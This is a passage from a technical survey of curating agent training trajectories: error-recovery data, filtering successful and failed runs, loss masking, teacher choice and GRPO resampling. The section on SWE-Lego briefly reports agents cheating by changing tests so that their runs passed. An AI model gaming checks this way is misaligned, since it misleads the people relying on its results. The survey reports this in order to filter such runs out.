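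Training on 6,000 of these recoveries raised the student's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 20.2% to 25.8%. Xie and colleagues don't compare this with SFT on ordinary successful runs, so the rise doesn't show that recoveries are better than other good data.

Their RL experiment is more informative. GRPO, a common RL method, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. The experiment modifies it so that a fifth of the groups of attempts start from a state in which the current model recently failed. Standard GRPO reached 28.0% and the modified version 34.8%. The difference is about six of the benchmark's 89 tasks, so chance may account for part of it. Starting from recent failures lets the practice material change as the model's weaknesses change, whereas the SFT data contain only the original model's mistakes.

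Even after all this training, the model recovered at most 32% of the time from four of the five kinds of error that Xie and colleagues examined. It recovered more often from incorrect use of commands, for which the shell usually prints a message identifying the problem.

The training prompt also states that the student's previous attempt failed. ReTerm's data therefore train the student to find and repair a failure already identified in the prompt. CUA-Recovery's data also train it to recognize when an attempt may have failed, and an agent working alone needs both skills.

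### Ranking successful runs

A developer with many successful runs can also favour those that contain recoveries. *TopoCurate* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing several attempts at each task. It merges turns with similar calls and similar results into one node of a graph. For each node $v$, it calculates $\Phi(v)$, the success rate of the attempts that pass through that node. A sharp fall in $\Phi$ marks a mistake, and a later rise marks a recovery.

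The recovery score of a run $\tau$ adds up these rises, each divided by the number of turns $k$ that it took:

$$S_{\text{ref}}(\tau) = \sum_{t \in \text{drops}} \frac{\Phi(v_{t+k}) - \Phi(v_t)}{k}.$$

If the chance of success falls to 0.2 after a mistake and returns to 0.7 two turns later, it rises by an average of 0.25 per turn during the recovery. If the recovery takes four turns, the average rise is half as much.

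The efficiency score looks for the worst detour. It compares the shortest known path $D(u,v)$ between two nodes with the path that the run took:

$$S_{\text{eff}}(\tau) = \min_{(u,v)} \frac{D(u,v)}{\text{len}(\tau_{u\to v})}.$$

The diversity score is higher for runs whose choices are uncommon but usually work. It is the average, over the run's nodes, of each node's success rate divided by $\log(1+P(v))$, where $P(v)$ is the branch's popularity.

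Yang and colleagues put the three scores on a common scale, take a weighted sum, and select the runs that score highest. They tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on Tau2, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company:

| Selection of successful runs | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No ranking | 45.1% |
| All three scores | 47.0% |
| Without recovery | 45.6% |
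| Without efficiency | 43.5% |
| Without diversity | 43.1% |

Recovery contributed the least of the three. Dropping it lowered performance by 1.4 points, while dropping efficiency or diversity made the ranking worse than using no ranking. This is possibly because the recovery score is a sum, so a run can raise it by getting into trouble repeatedly. The efficiency score counteracts this, but it also penalises the extra turns that any real recovery takes.

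Ranking takes little extra work if the developer already has several attempts per task. But it can only choose among recoveries from the teacher's successful attempts, so it doesn't supply the mistakes that only a weaker student makes.

### Which errors to keep

*JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), which trains agents for robots and smart toys, keeps or drops recoveries depending on what caused the error. It keeps a recovery if the agent made a valid request, the environment failed (through a timeout or an unavailable device, for example), and the agent then continued within the rules. It drops a run from SFT if the agent broke a rule, even if the agent later corrected itself. It then pairs these dropped runs with acceptable ones for the same task to train a reward model to tell them apart.

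There is a good case for this where actions have physical effects. A robot that skips a required confirmation has already moved by the time it apologises. Training on the whole run would teach the student to skip the confirmation as well as to apologise. The pairs use the violation without training the student to imitate it.

The argument against discarding runs that break rules is that the student will break rules too, and it will have seen no example of what to do next. The violations that Li and colleagues list include ordinary mistakes, such as invalid arguments and reliance on an outdated image. Their rule would discard the date-bug run because of a missing brace that did no harm. An agent learns from timeouts to retry or to report a problem, but not to question its own earlier decisions, which agents do poorly. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of MyPCBench tasks from a clean start, but it noticed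 at most 18.5% of its own earlier mistakes in tests by Hu and colleagues.

The damage a mistake does is probably a better guide to whether to keep it than its cause. A wrong path wastes one turn and is worth keeping with its repair, but a model should never imitate a skipped confirmation. Developers can also keep a violation in the context without training on it. ReTerm's rule check does this by ignoring violations that the teacher inherited from the student, and masking the faulty steps has the same effect within a single run.

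### Whether artificial errors help

Xie and colleagues criticize TermiGen because its invented mistakes may not resemble an agent's own. Hu and colleagues found a large difference between inserted and real errors when they labelled 100 trajectories from GUI-Reflection, a dataset made by inserting errors into successful phone tasks. In 71.2% of cases, the root cause was a faulty action, such as a click in the wrong place. Among real failures by their six agents, the figure was 19.1%, and wrong plans or misreadings of the screen were far more common. The inserted errors were visible at once, while the real ones took a median of 17 steps to show. TermiGen's critic also selects for visible errors, because it requires mistakes that produce informative feedback.

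In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of the errors matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100,000 steps of computer use from human demonstrations. In two versions, they replaced 10,000 of these steps with steps that show a mistake being noticed or repaired, which came from people in one version and from other agents in the other.

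| Source of the 10,000 recovery steps | Noticed an earlier error | Completed the task after an error | Success on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| Human mistakes | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Agents' mistakes | 26.6% | 19.5% | 18.8% |

Recoveries from agents' mistakes helped much more than recoveries from human mistakes, so the objection to injected errors has some force. But the human mistakes weren't injected, and the two sets of recoveries may also differ in how clearly they explain the problem. TermiGen's result shows that injected errors can still be better than the few that a strong teacher makes by accident. None of these experiments compares injected errors with a student's own on the same tasks and with the same amount of data. Bu and colleagues collected their errors from three other agents, so errors can be useful even when they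 aren't the student's own.

Injecting mistakes may also teach the student to make them. If the training loss covers the injected steps, a student that imitated TermiGen's data perfectly would make mistakes in a fifth of its turns. The TermiGen student still outperformed the one trained on normal runs, so any harm was smaller than the benefit. Hu, Xie, Bu and their colleagues avoid the risk by leaving the original mistakes in the context and training only on what follows.

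A model trained on recovery steps can learn to correct itself too often. Bu and colleagues varied the share of recovery steps in the training data and got the best OSWorld score, 21.4%, at 10%. At 30%, the score fell to 14.8%, below that of a model trained without recovery steps. In some failed runs, their finished agent wasted its budget reconsidering work that was fine.

The best share of 10% in Bu and colleagues' work counts individual steps in which the agent notices or repairs a mistake. Hu and colleagues trained only on recovery trajectories and still got better results from a clean start, but the two findings may not conflict, because a recovery trajectory in CUA-Recovery continues to the end of the task and probably consists mostly of ordinary work.

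## Discarding, keeping or masking flawed trajectories

A developer with a flawed run can discard it, train on all of it, or keep it as context and train only on its sound steps. The three options differ only in the weights of one loss function. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, give each turn $t$ of each trajectory $\tau$ its own weight $w_{\tau,t}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t} w_{\tau,t} \sum_{j} \log p_\theta(a_{t,j} \mid h_t, a_{t,<j}).$$

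Here $h_t$ is everything before the agent's message in turn $t$, and $a_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th token of that message. Discarding a run sets all its weights to 0, and training on all of it sets them to 1. Loss masking sets the weights of the faulty turns to 0 and the rest to 1. The faulty turns stay in the history of later turns, so the student learns what the teacher did after the mistake. In the date-bug run, a mask would cover the request with the missing brace and the one with the wrong path, and the student would train on the other three turns.

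Masking can change the student's choices as much as a zero-error rule does, without losing the recoveries. In the earlier example of an agent that either guesses a path or lists the directory, the zero-error rule cut guesses from 50% to 29% of the choices. Masking the wrong guesses also gives 29%, because it leaves the right guesses (20% of all choices) and the listings (50%), and $0.2/(0.2+0.5) \approx 0.29$. Masking also keeps the teacher's next step after each wrong guess, which the zero-error rule discards.

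Masking a bad step stops SFT from making that step more likely, but it doesn't push the model away from it, whereas RL can do so by giving the step a negative weight. The hard part of masking is identifying which steps are faulty.

### Nemotron-Terminal

Strict filtering did badly in the work behind Nemotron-Terminal, a family of command-line agents from February 2026. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt a large set of synthetic tasks. They then trained Qwen3-8B on all the runs, on those the teacher completed, or on those that passed the tests:

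| Runs kept | Number | Share of all runs | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 264,207 | 100% | 12.4% |
| Completed | 104,603 | 40% | 6.74% |
| Successful | 83,448 | 32% | 5.06% |

The model scored 2.5% before training. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the three scores correspond to about 11, 6 and 4.5 solved tasks. Each score has a reported uncertainty of just over 2 percentage points, so the two filtered versions are indistinguishable, but both score well below the unfiltered one.

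Pi and colleagues suggest that the strict filters discarded too much data, and that failed runs teach the model about realistic errors and recoveries. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the amount of data and its composition changed together. The amount of training also changed, since with their usual settings of two passes over the data and 128 samples per update, the unfiltered model gets about 4,100 updates and the one trained on successes gets about 1,300.

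The filters may also have changed the mix of tasks. A model wrote some of the tasks by adapting existing problems and others by combining basic command-line skills. Without any filter, 124,366 runs on adapted problems gave a score of 6.18%, while 139,841 runs on skill-based tasks gave 12.4%, the same as both sets together. Removing the runs on adapted problems, 47% of the data, would therefore not have lowered the score. The developers don't report how many runs of each kind passed the filters. If the filters mainly removed skill-based runs, that alone could explain much of the drop.

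Failing the tests is also weak evidence of a bad run here. A model wrote the tests, and the synthetic tasks had no reference solutions to check the tests against, so some failed runs were probably correct.

A second experiment used tasks converted from existing mathematics, programming and bug-fixing prompts. The tasks had no tests, so the only filter was to keep completed runs. This removed 13% of the data, and the score fell from 9.66% to 8.09%, a difference within the uncertainty.

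### What a size-matched test would show

A better design would use the same number of runs and the same number of updates in every version of the experiment. For Nemotron-Terminal, it could compare three sets of 83,448 runs:

1. the successful runs
2. a random sample of all runs
3. a random sample with the same mix of task sources and difficulty as the successful runs

If the first two sets gave similar scores, the drop would come from the amount of data. If the second did much better, the composition of the data would matter, and the third set would show why. A low score for the third would suggest that the mix of tasks was responsible, while a high score would mean that the failed runs were useful. A developer would need to train several models on each set, because chance differences between training runs can be as large as the effects being measured.

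This is only possible if the developer keeps the failed runs. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, keeps structurally valid failures and labels them by outcome. Its command-line data include 8,488 successes and 3,165 failures from Claude Opus 4.6, and 7,260 successes and 3,396 failures from GLM-5.2, so anyone can build a training set from all the runs or only the successes.

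Slinko and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on either 5,000 successful or 5,000 failed bug-fixing runs from a public collection. The model's score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 30.9% with the successes and to an average of 28.5% with the failures, so the failures alone gave about 90% of the improvement that the successes did. But a model trained on both sets also scored 28.5%, which is 2.4 points lower than with the successes alone, despite twice the data. The two sets are the same size, but the failures may come from harder tasks.

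Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, ran size-matched comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only a small number of added parameters. The agent runs came from a collection of 67,074, of which 47.9% were successful. Models of this size solve almost nothing on SWE-Bench Verified, so Han measured each model's loss on the agent's tokens in runs it hadn't seen, where lower loss means better prediction.

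Keeping only successes made no significant difference. With 500 runs, the loss was 0.4786 for successes and 0.4737 for a random sample, and doubling the random sample to 1,000 runs reduced it to 0.4140. Han then ranked the successful runs by a quality score. It rewards runs with few repeated errors, few steps for the task, varied actions, and later use of what the agent observed. With 2,000 runs, this selection began to matter:

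| Unseen runs used for the test | Loss after training on a random sample | Loss after training on the top-scoring runs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest quality scores | 0.3871 | 0.3732 |
| Random | 0.3939 | 0.3943 |
| Lowest quality scores | 0.4190 | 0.4269 |

Han emphasises the statistically significant improvement in the first row, but the model trained on top-scoring runs did no better on ordinary runs and slightly worse on messy ones. The first test also favours that model, because the same score selected both its training data and the test runs. These results are what we would expect from selection bias, with the student getting better at continuing clean histories and worse at continuing messy ones. The losses don't measure how many tasks the student would solve, since a model can lower its loss on messy runs by predicting the teacher's mistakes as well as its repairs.

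### When filtering helps

*Terminal-Universe* (2026) compares training on filtered and unfiltered runs, using a much stronger student, Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 46.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 before training. The teacher, Qwen3.7-Max, attempted tasks within one software project and tasks that required it to study a second project first. The filter kept only runs that passed every test.

On the single-project tasks, training on 35,100 unfiltered runs gave a score of 56.0%, and training on only the 25,400 successful ones gave 56.4%. On the harder two-project tasks, 7,100 unfiltered runs gave 53.2% and the 3,500 successful ones gave 55.4%. Filtering therefore halved the harder data without lowering the score. It may have raised the score slightly, but scores varied by 2 to 3 points between evaluations, so the 2.2-point difference could be chance. The filtered sets were smaller and did at least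 as well, so the quantity of data can't explain the result.

Filtering helped most by far in *daVinci-Agency*, where unfiltered data halved the model's average score and filtered data raised it slightly. Both versions list 1,181 tasks, so the number of tasks doesn't explain the difference. But the filter also gave the agent a chance to repair its work. GLM-4.6 compared each code change with the one that human developers had made and scored it from 0 to 1. If the score was below 0.8, the agent got written feedback and could revise its work, for up to three rounds, before the filter discarded the run. The filtered data may therefore contain many repaired runs, and the comparison tests filtering and repair together. The filter also didn't run any tests, so the score only measured how well the code agreed with the human solution in the judgment of GLM-4.6, which had also written the code.

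The collapse without filtering, from 0.608 to 0.090 on SWE-Bench, is harder to explain. GLM-4.6 was both teacher and student, and training a model on a fair sample of its own output should, on average, leave it about the same, because it already gives that output the right probabilities. The change of harness may have contributed, since the runs came from SII-CLI and mini-swe-agent while the test used SWE-agent. It can't be the whole explanation, because the filtered runs presumably came from the same two harnesses, but the filter may have removed runs with some fault that was especially damaging in SWE-agent.

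Other developers' datasets also harmed the same model. Its SWE-Bench score fell to 0.404 after training on 66,000 runs from SWE-Smith and to 0.184 after training on 59,939 runs from CodeAgent. Fine-tuning can easily damage a model that is already good at a task, whether or not its training data is filtered, so the result is poor evidence of how much failed runs would harm a weaker student.

### Masking with a critic

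Slinko and colleagues propose keeping failed runs but masking their harmful steps. A second model, the critic, labels each step as good, unnecessary or harmful. The student model trains on the good and unnecessary steps. The harmful ones stay in its context, but it isn't trained to produce them. Labeling 5,000 runs with Claude Sonnet 4 as the critic cost $660, or about 13 cents per run.

| Training data | Share of SWE-Bench Verified solved | Solved at least once in seven runs |
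|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures, no masking | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Successes only | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Successes and failures, harmful steps masked in failures | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Successes and failures, harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% | 41.2% |

Masking the failures raised the score by 3.7 points over training on the same 10,000 runs without a mask. It beat training on successes alone by only 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), and the successes-only model had half as many runs. Both models solved the same share of tasks at least once, so the masked model seems to be more consistent rather than able to solve new problems.

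The smaller difference is uncertain because training results vary by chance. Slinko and colleagues found that two models trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. They repeated the training only for the failed runs, with three unmasked models and two masked ones. In that comparison, masking helped by about 1.1 points, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.8, which is better evidence that masking works, though the effect is small.

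It's surprising that masking worked with this critic, which found only 28% of the harmful steps in a hand-labelled sample of 444 steps. Of the steps it called harmful, 40% were not. If 24% of the steps in failed runs are mistakes, the upper end of the researchers' estimate, masking at these rates would reduce the share of mistakes among the trained steps only to about 19%. The critic may catch the most damaging mistakes, or part of the measured gain may be luck.

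The low precision may also explain why masking steps in the successful runs lowered performance. The critic is instructed to imagine the shortest correct solution and mark steps that move away from it, such as opening an irrelevant file. An agent that doesn't yet know where the bug is will open some irrelevant files, and in a successful run this search is often how it finds the right one. Masking these steps teaches the student to skip the search. But the critic flagged only 4.1% of the steps in successful runs, which seems too few to cause a 2.8-point drop, so random variation may have contributed.

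### Masking by error message

A simpler method is to look for error messages in the tool replies. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses text patterns to find these messages and masks the agent turn that caused each one, within runs that passed or nearly passed the outcome filter. This takes almost no compute and needs no critic.

| Student | Training order | Without masking | With masking |
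|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All runs mixed | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Easy runs first | 40.2% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | All runs mixed | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Easy runs first | 50.4% | 52.6% |

On SWE-Bench Verified, masking added between 2.0 and 3.0 points in all four comparisons. Each gain is small, but their consistency is encouraging. The number of runs was the same with and without masking, so these comparisons don't have Nemotron-Terminal's problem.

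The method must not treat every error as a mistake, since an agent that runs a failing test has done nothing wrong. Tao and colleagues' method description exempts errors that arise when the agent reproduces a bug or runs tests from masking, but their introduction lists failing tests among what they mask. In the date-bug run, the student learns to begin by running the tests only if the exemption applies.

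Some mistakes, such as a wrong plan or a misread instruction, can also produce no error message. In CUA-Recovery, agents' real mistakes took a median of 17 steps to show. By then, the turn next to the error message may be reasonable, and the mask would cover that turn instead of the mistake. The two methods have different weaknesses, so a developer could use patterns to find malformed calls and a critic to find bad decisions.

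Tao and colleagues also loosened their outcome filter. They first removed successful runs in which the agent had cheated, for example by changing the tests, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 40.4% to 41.0%. They then added 4,000 failed runs in which the agent had found every file that needed changing but hadn't fixed the bug, and the score rose to 42.2%. The added runs made the dataset 28% larger, so some of the gain may come from having more data. Including them is still sensible because they show how to find a bug, although they also contain failed fixes.

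Some developers train on even smaller parts of a run. Besides whole trajectories, Jin and colleagues build examples that teach the student a single next step. That step and its result must be correct, but the history before it may contain mistakes if the step corrects or avoids them. For sessions with several requests from a simulated user, *Terminal-Universe* cuts off any failed rounds at the end and keeps sessions with at least two successful rounds. Earlier failures stay, and 69.6% of the 3,079 sessions contain one that the agent later repaired. Cutting off the end works well when a run goes wrong late and never recovers, because the removed part contains no repair to learn from.

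### The better agent can be the worse teacher

These methods all try to remove bad steps, but a run without bad steps can still be poor training data. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) turned questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into command-line tasks, a collection they call Terminal-Lego, and used them to compare four teachers. They kept 8,100 successful runs from each teacher, all on the same tasks. They also made a smaller set of 1,700 tasks on which no teacher's run contained an error message.

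| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Turns per run | Student's score, 8,100 successes | Student's score, 1,700 error-free successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 19.5% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 20.6% | 19.1% |

Claude scored highest of the agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but Qwen3-32B scored lowest when it was trained on Claude's trajectories. DeepSeek was the weakest agent, and training on its trajectories gave the best student score. An outcome filter can't distinguish the two sets of trajectories, because every run in the comparison was successful.

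The last column gives the results under a zero-error rule, which lowered scores by 4 to 6 points for three of the teachers and by 1.5 for DeepSeek. As in Nemotron-Terminal, several things changed at once. The error-free set is 79% smaller, and its tasks are probably easy, since four different models all avoided errors on them. DeepSeek was still the best teacher after this filter, so its advantage doesn't depend on visible errors and recoveries.

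Yang and colleagues think DeepSeek is a better teacher because it inspects the relevant files before it acts. They measure this with the targeted observation ratio, the share of a run's action commands for which the agent had already inspected the same path or a related one. Printing `src/dates.py` before editing it counts, but printing an unrelated file doesn't. The ratio was 13.4% for DeepSeek and 2.5% for Claude. A strong model can often infer what a file contains and edit it correctly without reading it, but a weaker student trained to do the same will infer the wrong contents.

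The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Yang and colleagues instructed Claude to inspect the environment thoroughly before changing anything. Claude's ratio rose to 6.6%, and the score of a student trained on its runs for the same 8,100 tasks rose from 15.4% to 19.5%. Claude also solved 95.4% of tasks, up from 88.7%. Asking a teacher to work in a way that the student can copy may therefore help more than filtering the teacher's output.

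Selecting runs by this ratio helped less. When trained on successful DeepSeek runs from the same 1,100 hard tasks, a student scored 14.6% with high-ratio runs, 13.8% with randomly selected runs and 11.8% with low-ratio runs. The gain over random selection is less than one task out of 89, so the ratio is mainly useful for avoiding the worst runs.

Yang and colleagues also used masking to test the idea. When they masked the turns in which DeepSeek inspected its environment, the student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. That mask covered 40% of the turns, so they ran a fairer test of three masks that each covered the same, smaller number of turns. Masking random turns gave 19.1%, masking inspections unrelated to later actions gave 19.7%, and masking the relevant inspections gave 17.2%. Masking by error message could therefore hide relevant inspections, because looking for a file that may not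 exist is an inspection and often returns an error.

Yang and colleagues conclude that error recovery isn't decisive, partly because the longest successful runs on hard tasks worked slightly less well as training data than the shortest (12.7% against 13.9%). The longest runs had more turns with errors, an average of 3.8 compared with 2.7, but because they also had more turns overall, the share with errors was about the same (31% compared with 30%). Since the test hardly varied that share, it doesn't contradict the gains from recovery data in CUA-Recovery and TermiGen.

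### Filtering by behaviour and outcome

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, train agents to fine-tune other models and filter the agents' runs by behaviour and outcome. The behaviour filter removes runs with poor practices, such as repeatedly changing the training recipe without examining any failures, or never submitting a final model. The outcome filter removes runs whose final model is no better than the starting model.

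Researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on runs that passed a behaviour filter, an outcome filter or both, then had it improve three small models on four benchmarks. On a scale where 0 means no improvement and 100 means matching the official instruction-tuned version, the behaviour filter alone gave 30.7, the outcome filter alone 26.1, and both together 53.3. If all three training sets came from the same pool, the set that passed both filters gave the best result despite being the smallest.

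This may be because a careless run can improve a model by luck and a careful run can achieve nothing, so each filter removes bad examples that the other keeps. The set that passed both filters held 324 sessions, split into 1,240 training trajectories, but Gao and colleagues don't give the sizes of the other two sets or a score for unfiltered data. The test also covers only 12 combinations of model and benchmark. One benchmark, on function calling, accounts for more than half of the gain from adding the outcome filter to the behaviour filter.

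Many of the training tasks involved difficult mathematics, but the outcome filter removed most runs on these tasks because few produced an improvement. The trained agent then scored 0 on AIME, a mathematics competition, with both filters.

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, avoid this problem by keeping unfinished runs that contain useful work. They collected two runs on each of 1,535 long command-line tasks and kept 2,852 of the 3,070 runs (93%). The teacher succeeded only 50% of the time on a sample of 100 tasks. If that rate holds for the rest, nearly half of the runs they kept had failed.

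Training on these runs raised Qwen3.5-27B from 41.6% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The same model reached 52.8% in *Terminal-Universe* with 32,000 filtered runs, so a small, loosely filtered dataset can compete with a much larger, strictly filtered one. The loose filter may not be the reason, because the two projects used different teachers and tasks, and Zou and colleagues' runs are much longer, averaging 53 turns. Training a version only on their successful runs would have shown what the failures added.

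### Why the results conflict

The main comparisons of filtered and unfiltered or failed runs differ in several ways that could change the result:

| Comparison | Student's score before training | Source of the runs | Number of runs after filtering | Effect of keeping only accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi and colleagues | 2.5% | Stronger model | 32% as many | −7.3 points |
| Slinko and colleagues, successes against failures | 7.0% | Stronger model | The same | +2.4 points |
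| *Terminal-Universe*, one project | 46.2% | Stronger model | 72% as many | +0.4 points |
| *Terminal-Universe*, two projects | 46.2% | Stronger model | 49% as many | +2.2 points |
| *daVinci-Agency*, on SWE-Bench | 60.8% | The student itself | The same number of tasks | +52.8 points |

The student's starting level probably explains part of the pattern. A model that solves almost nothing must first learn how the harness works, what a valid command looks like and how to move around a file system. It can learn this nearly as well from a failed run as from a successful one, which fits the 90% figure from Slinko and colleagues. A model that already knows these things has less to learn from failed runs, and training on them can harm it more.

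For stronger students, the source of the runs can matter more than the filter. *Terminal-Universe* trained Qwen3.5-27B on 35,800 existing runs from other agents, and the model's score fell from 46.2% to 40.3%. Training it instead on the same number of new, unfiltered runs, which Qwen3.7-Max generated on tasks recovered from such existing runs, raised the score to 52.9%. The 12.6-point difference between the two sets of runs is much larger than the effect of filtering in the same project.

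The size of the student model may also matter. Yang and colleagues trained two models on 2,500 failed DeepSeek runs. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 16.1%, slightly more than when it was trained on 8,100 successful Claude runs, but the 8-billion-parameter model rose only from 2.5% to 3.5%. They suggest that only a sufficiently capable student can pick out the useful parts of a failed run.

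This makes the Nemotron-Terminal result harder to attribute to the value of failures, because the two projects used the same student, teacher, harness and benchmark. The student, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, scored 10.5% after training on 8,100 successful runs on Terminal-Lego tasks, but 5.06% after training on 83,448 successful runs on Nemotron-Terminal's synthetic tasks. The second set had about ten times as many successful runs and led to about half the score, so neither the number of runs nor their success can be the main reason for the low result.

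The training settings may differ, but the tasks and their tests are a more likely cause. Every Terminal-Lego task had a reference solution that passed its tests, while Nemotron-Terminal's synthetic tasks had no reference solutions. If the tests are unreliable, a success filter discards some correct work, keeps some incorrect work, and favours tasks whose tests are easy to pass. Loosening such a filter can raise the score even if the student learns very little from real failures.

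## Preferring clean rollouts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own current attempts, called rollouts. Developers use the same format and error checks, but a failed rollout can still be useful because training can make the model less likely to repeat it.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does this by comparing attempts at the same task. The model makes $G$ attempts, and each gets a reward $r_i$, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

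$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of every agent token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it in an attempt with a negative one. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that task.

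All tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so training on a successful attempt that contains a failed tool call reinforces the failed call as well as the repair. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect while training models to solve competition mathematics with Python. Under plain GRPO, the share of tool calls that failed in correct attempts fell at first, then levelled off at about 15% for Qwen2.5-32B and 10% for Qwen3-14B.

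### Resample-on-Correct

Their remedy, Resample-on-Correct, draws $2G$ attempts and trains on $G$ of them. With $G=16$, the model makes 32 attempts at each problem. The method keeps a random half of the failures, so that the model still learns from many kinds of failure. It also keeps half of the successes, but favours those with a low penalty. The penalty is the sum of a tool-error ratio and a format penalty:

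$$p_{\text{err}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if there are no tool calls} \\ \dfrac{\text{failed calls}}{\text{all calls}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$p_{\text{format}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if there are no answer tags} \\ \min\!\left(1, \dfrac{\text{answer tags} - 1}{\text{turns}}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The answer tags mark the final answer, and a correct format has exactly one. Three correct attempts would score as follows:

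| Attempt | Tool-error ratio | Format penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 calls with 2 failures, 5 turns, 2 answer tags | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| No tool calls, 1 answer tag | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Every call works, 1 answer tag | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule therefore rewards tool use as well as cleanliness. A correct solution without tools ranks below one with two failed calls and a duplicated answer. Shang and colleagues chose the value of 0.5 to encourage tool use, but it favours unnecessary calls on problems that need no code.

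The chance of keeping a success is inversely proportional to its penalty, which is undefined when the penalty is 0. The paper doesn't explain how the sampler handles this case, which strongly affects how many recoveries are kept. Suppose a problem has 16 successes, 8 of them clean and 8 with a penalty of 0.4, and the sampler keeps 8. If the code adds 0.1 to every penalty, about 6 of the 8 kept successes will be clean on average. If it adds 0.01, between 7 and 8 will be clean, so almost no recoveries are kept.

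Short successes also have an advantage, as they do under a zero-error rule, because they are more likely to be completely clean.

Unlike a filter on SFT data, this method hardly changes the balance between tasks. It halves both successes and failures, so a problem's success rate and the advantages stay about the same in the kept group. If a problem has only one success, the rounding in the paper's rule keeps it, however messy it is. Shang and colleagues also set their released code to require at least two successes and two failures per problem and to reject groups in which all rewards are equal.

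### The effect on errors, accuracy and length

With resampling, the share of failed calls in correct attempts kept falling instead of levelling off. In a comparison over 300 training steps, Shang and colleagues also found higher accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and substantially shorter responses. They show these changes as training curves but don't state their sizes in the text. After 510 steps, the finished 14-billion-parameter model scored 80.6% on the 2024 competition and 69.8% on the 2025 one.

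The version without resampling used only 16 attempts per problem, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. If the model solves a problem 3% of the time, 16 attempts have a 39% chance of including a success and 32 attempts have a 62% chance. With 32 attempts, more hard problems produce a learning signal, whether or not the method prefers clean successes. A fairer control would draw 32 attempts and keep a random half of the successes.

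A simpler approach would be to penalize each failed call in the reward. Shang and colleagues rejected this because a model can avoid the penalty by exploring less, especially early in training. Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that could choose whether to use tools. Adding a tool penalty to the reward lowered its average score on four benchmarks from 51.9 to 46.0. The penalty applied to all tool use, so the result doesn't show what a penalty for errors alone would do. A bonus for tool use also lowered the average, to 50.8, which is a reason to be careful with the 0.5 default in Resample-on-Correct.

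Shang and colleagues also reduced the chance that successful attempts with repeated text would stay in the training data, but this lowered the model's reasoning scores. In the affected attempts, the model had often checked its result by making two similar calls with different inputs. This is good practice, but a simple text filter can flag it as repetition.

### Rewriting attempts to remove errors

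Drawing twice as many attempts is expensive, since generation usually takes more than 80% of the time in RL training. Xu, Chen and Li (2026), in *CLEANER*, instead edit the attempts they already have. Their method works during generation:

1. When a block of Python fails, the system shows the model the error and lets it try again, up to three times.
2. If a correction runs, the system deletes the failed code and the error message and puts the correction in their place.
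3. If the two versions of the code are similar, the original reasoning stays. If they differ a lot, the reasoning that the model wrote after the error replaces it.
4. The attempt continues from the cleaned history.

The training data then show the model getting the code right the first time, which it didn't do. A filter only reweights what a model did, but CLEANER can add an action that the model never takes after history $h$. The model wrote the correction after seeing $h$, the failed code and the error, but the record places it directly after $h$. Xu and colleagues recompute the correction's probability under the cleaned history before training on it. The update then starts from the right probability, but the model may still never have written the correction without the error message.

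The harm from removing errors from a record depends on what the error message contains. If the code fails because of a missing bracket, the model could have avoided the mistake without seeing the message, so the cleaned record is a good example to learn from. But if a data-analysis agent asks for a column called `price`, the error may list the real columns, including `unit_price`. The cleaned record then shows the agent choosing `unit_price` without having looked, and a model trained on it may learn to guess. Answer forcing has the same problem, because the teacher sees the answer. The problem is probably small in mathematics, where code seldom depends on unknown files or data.

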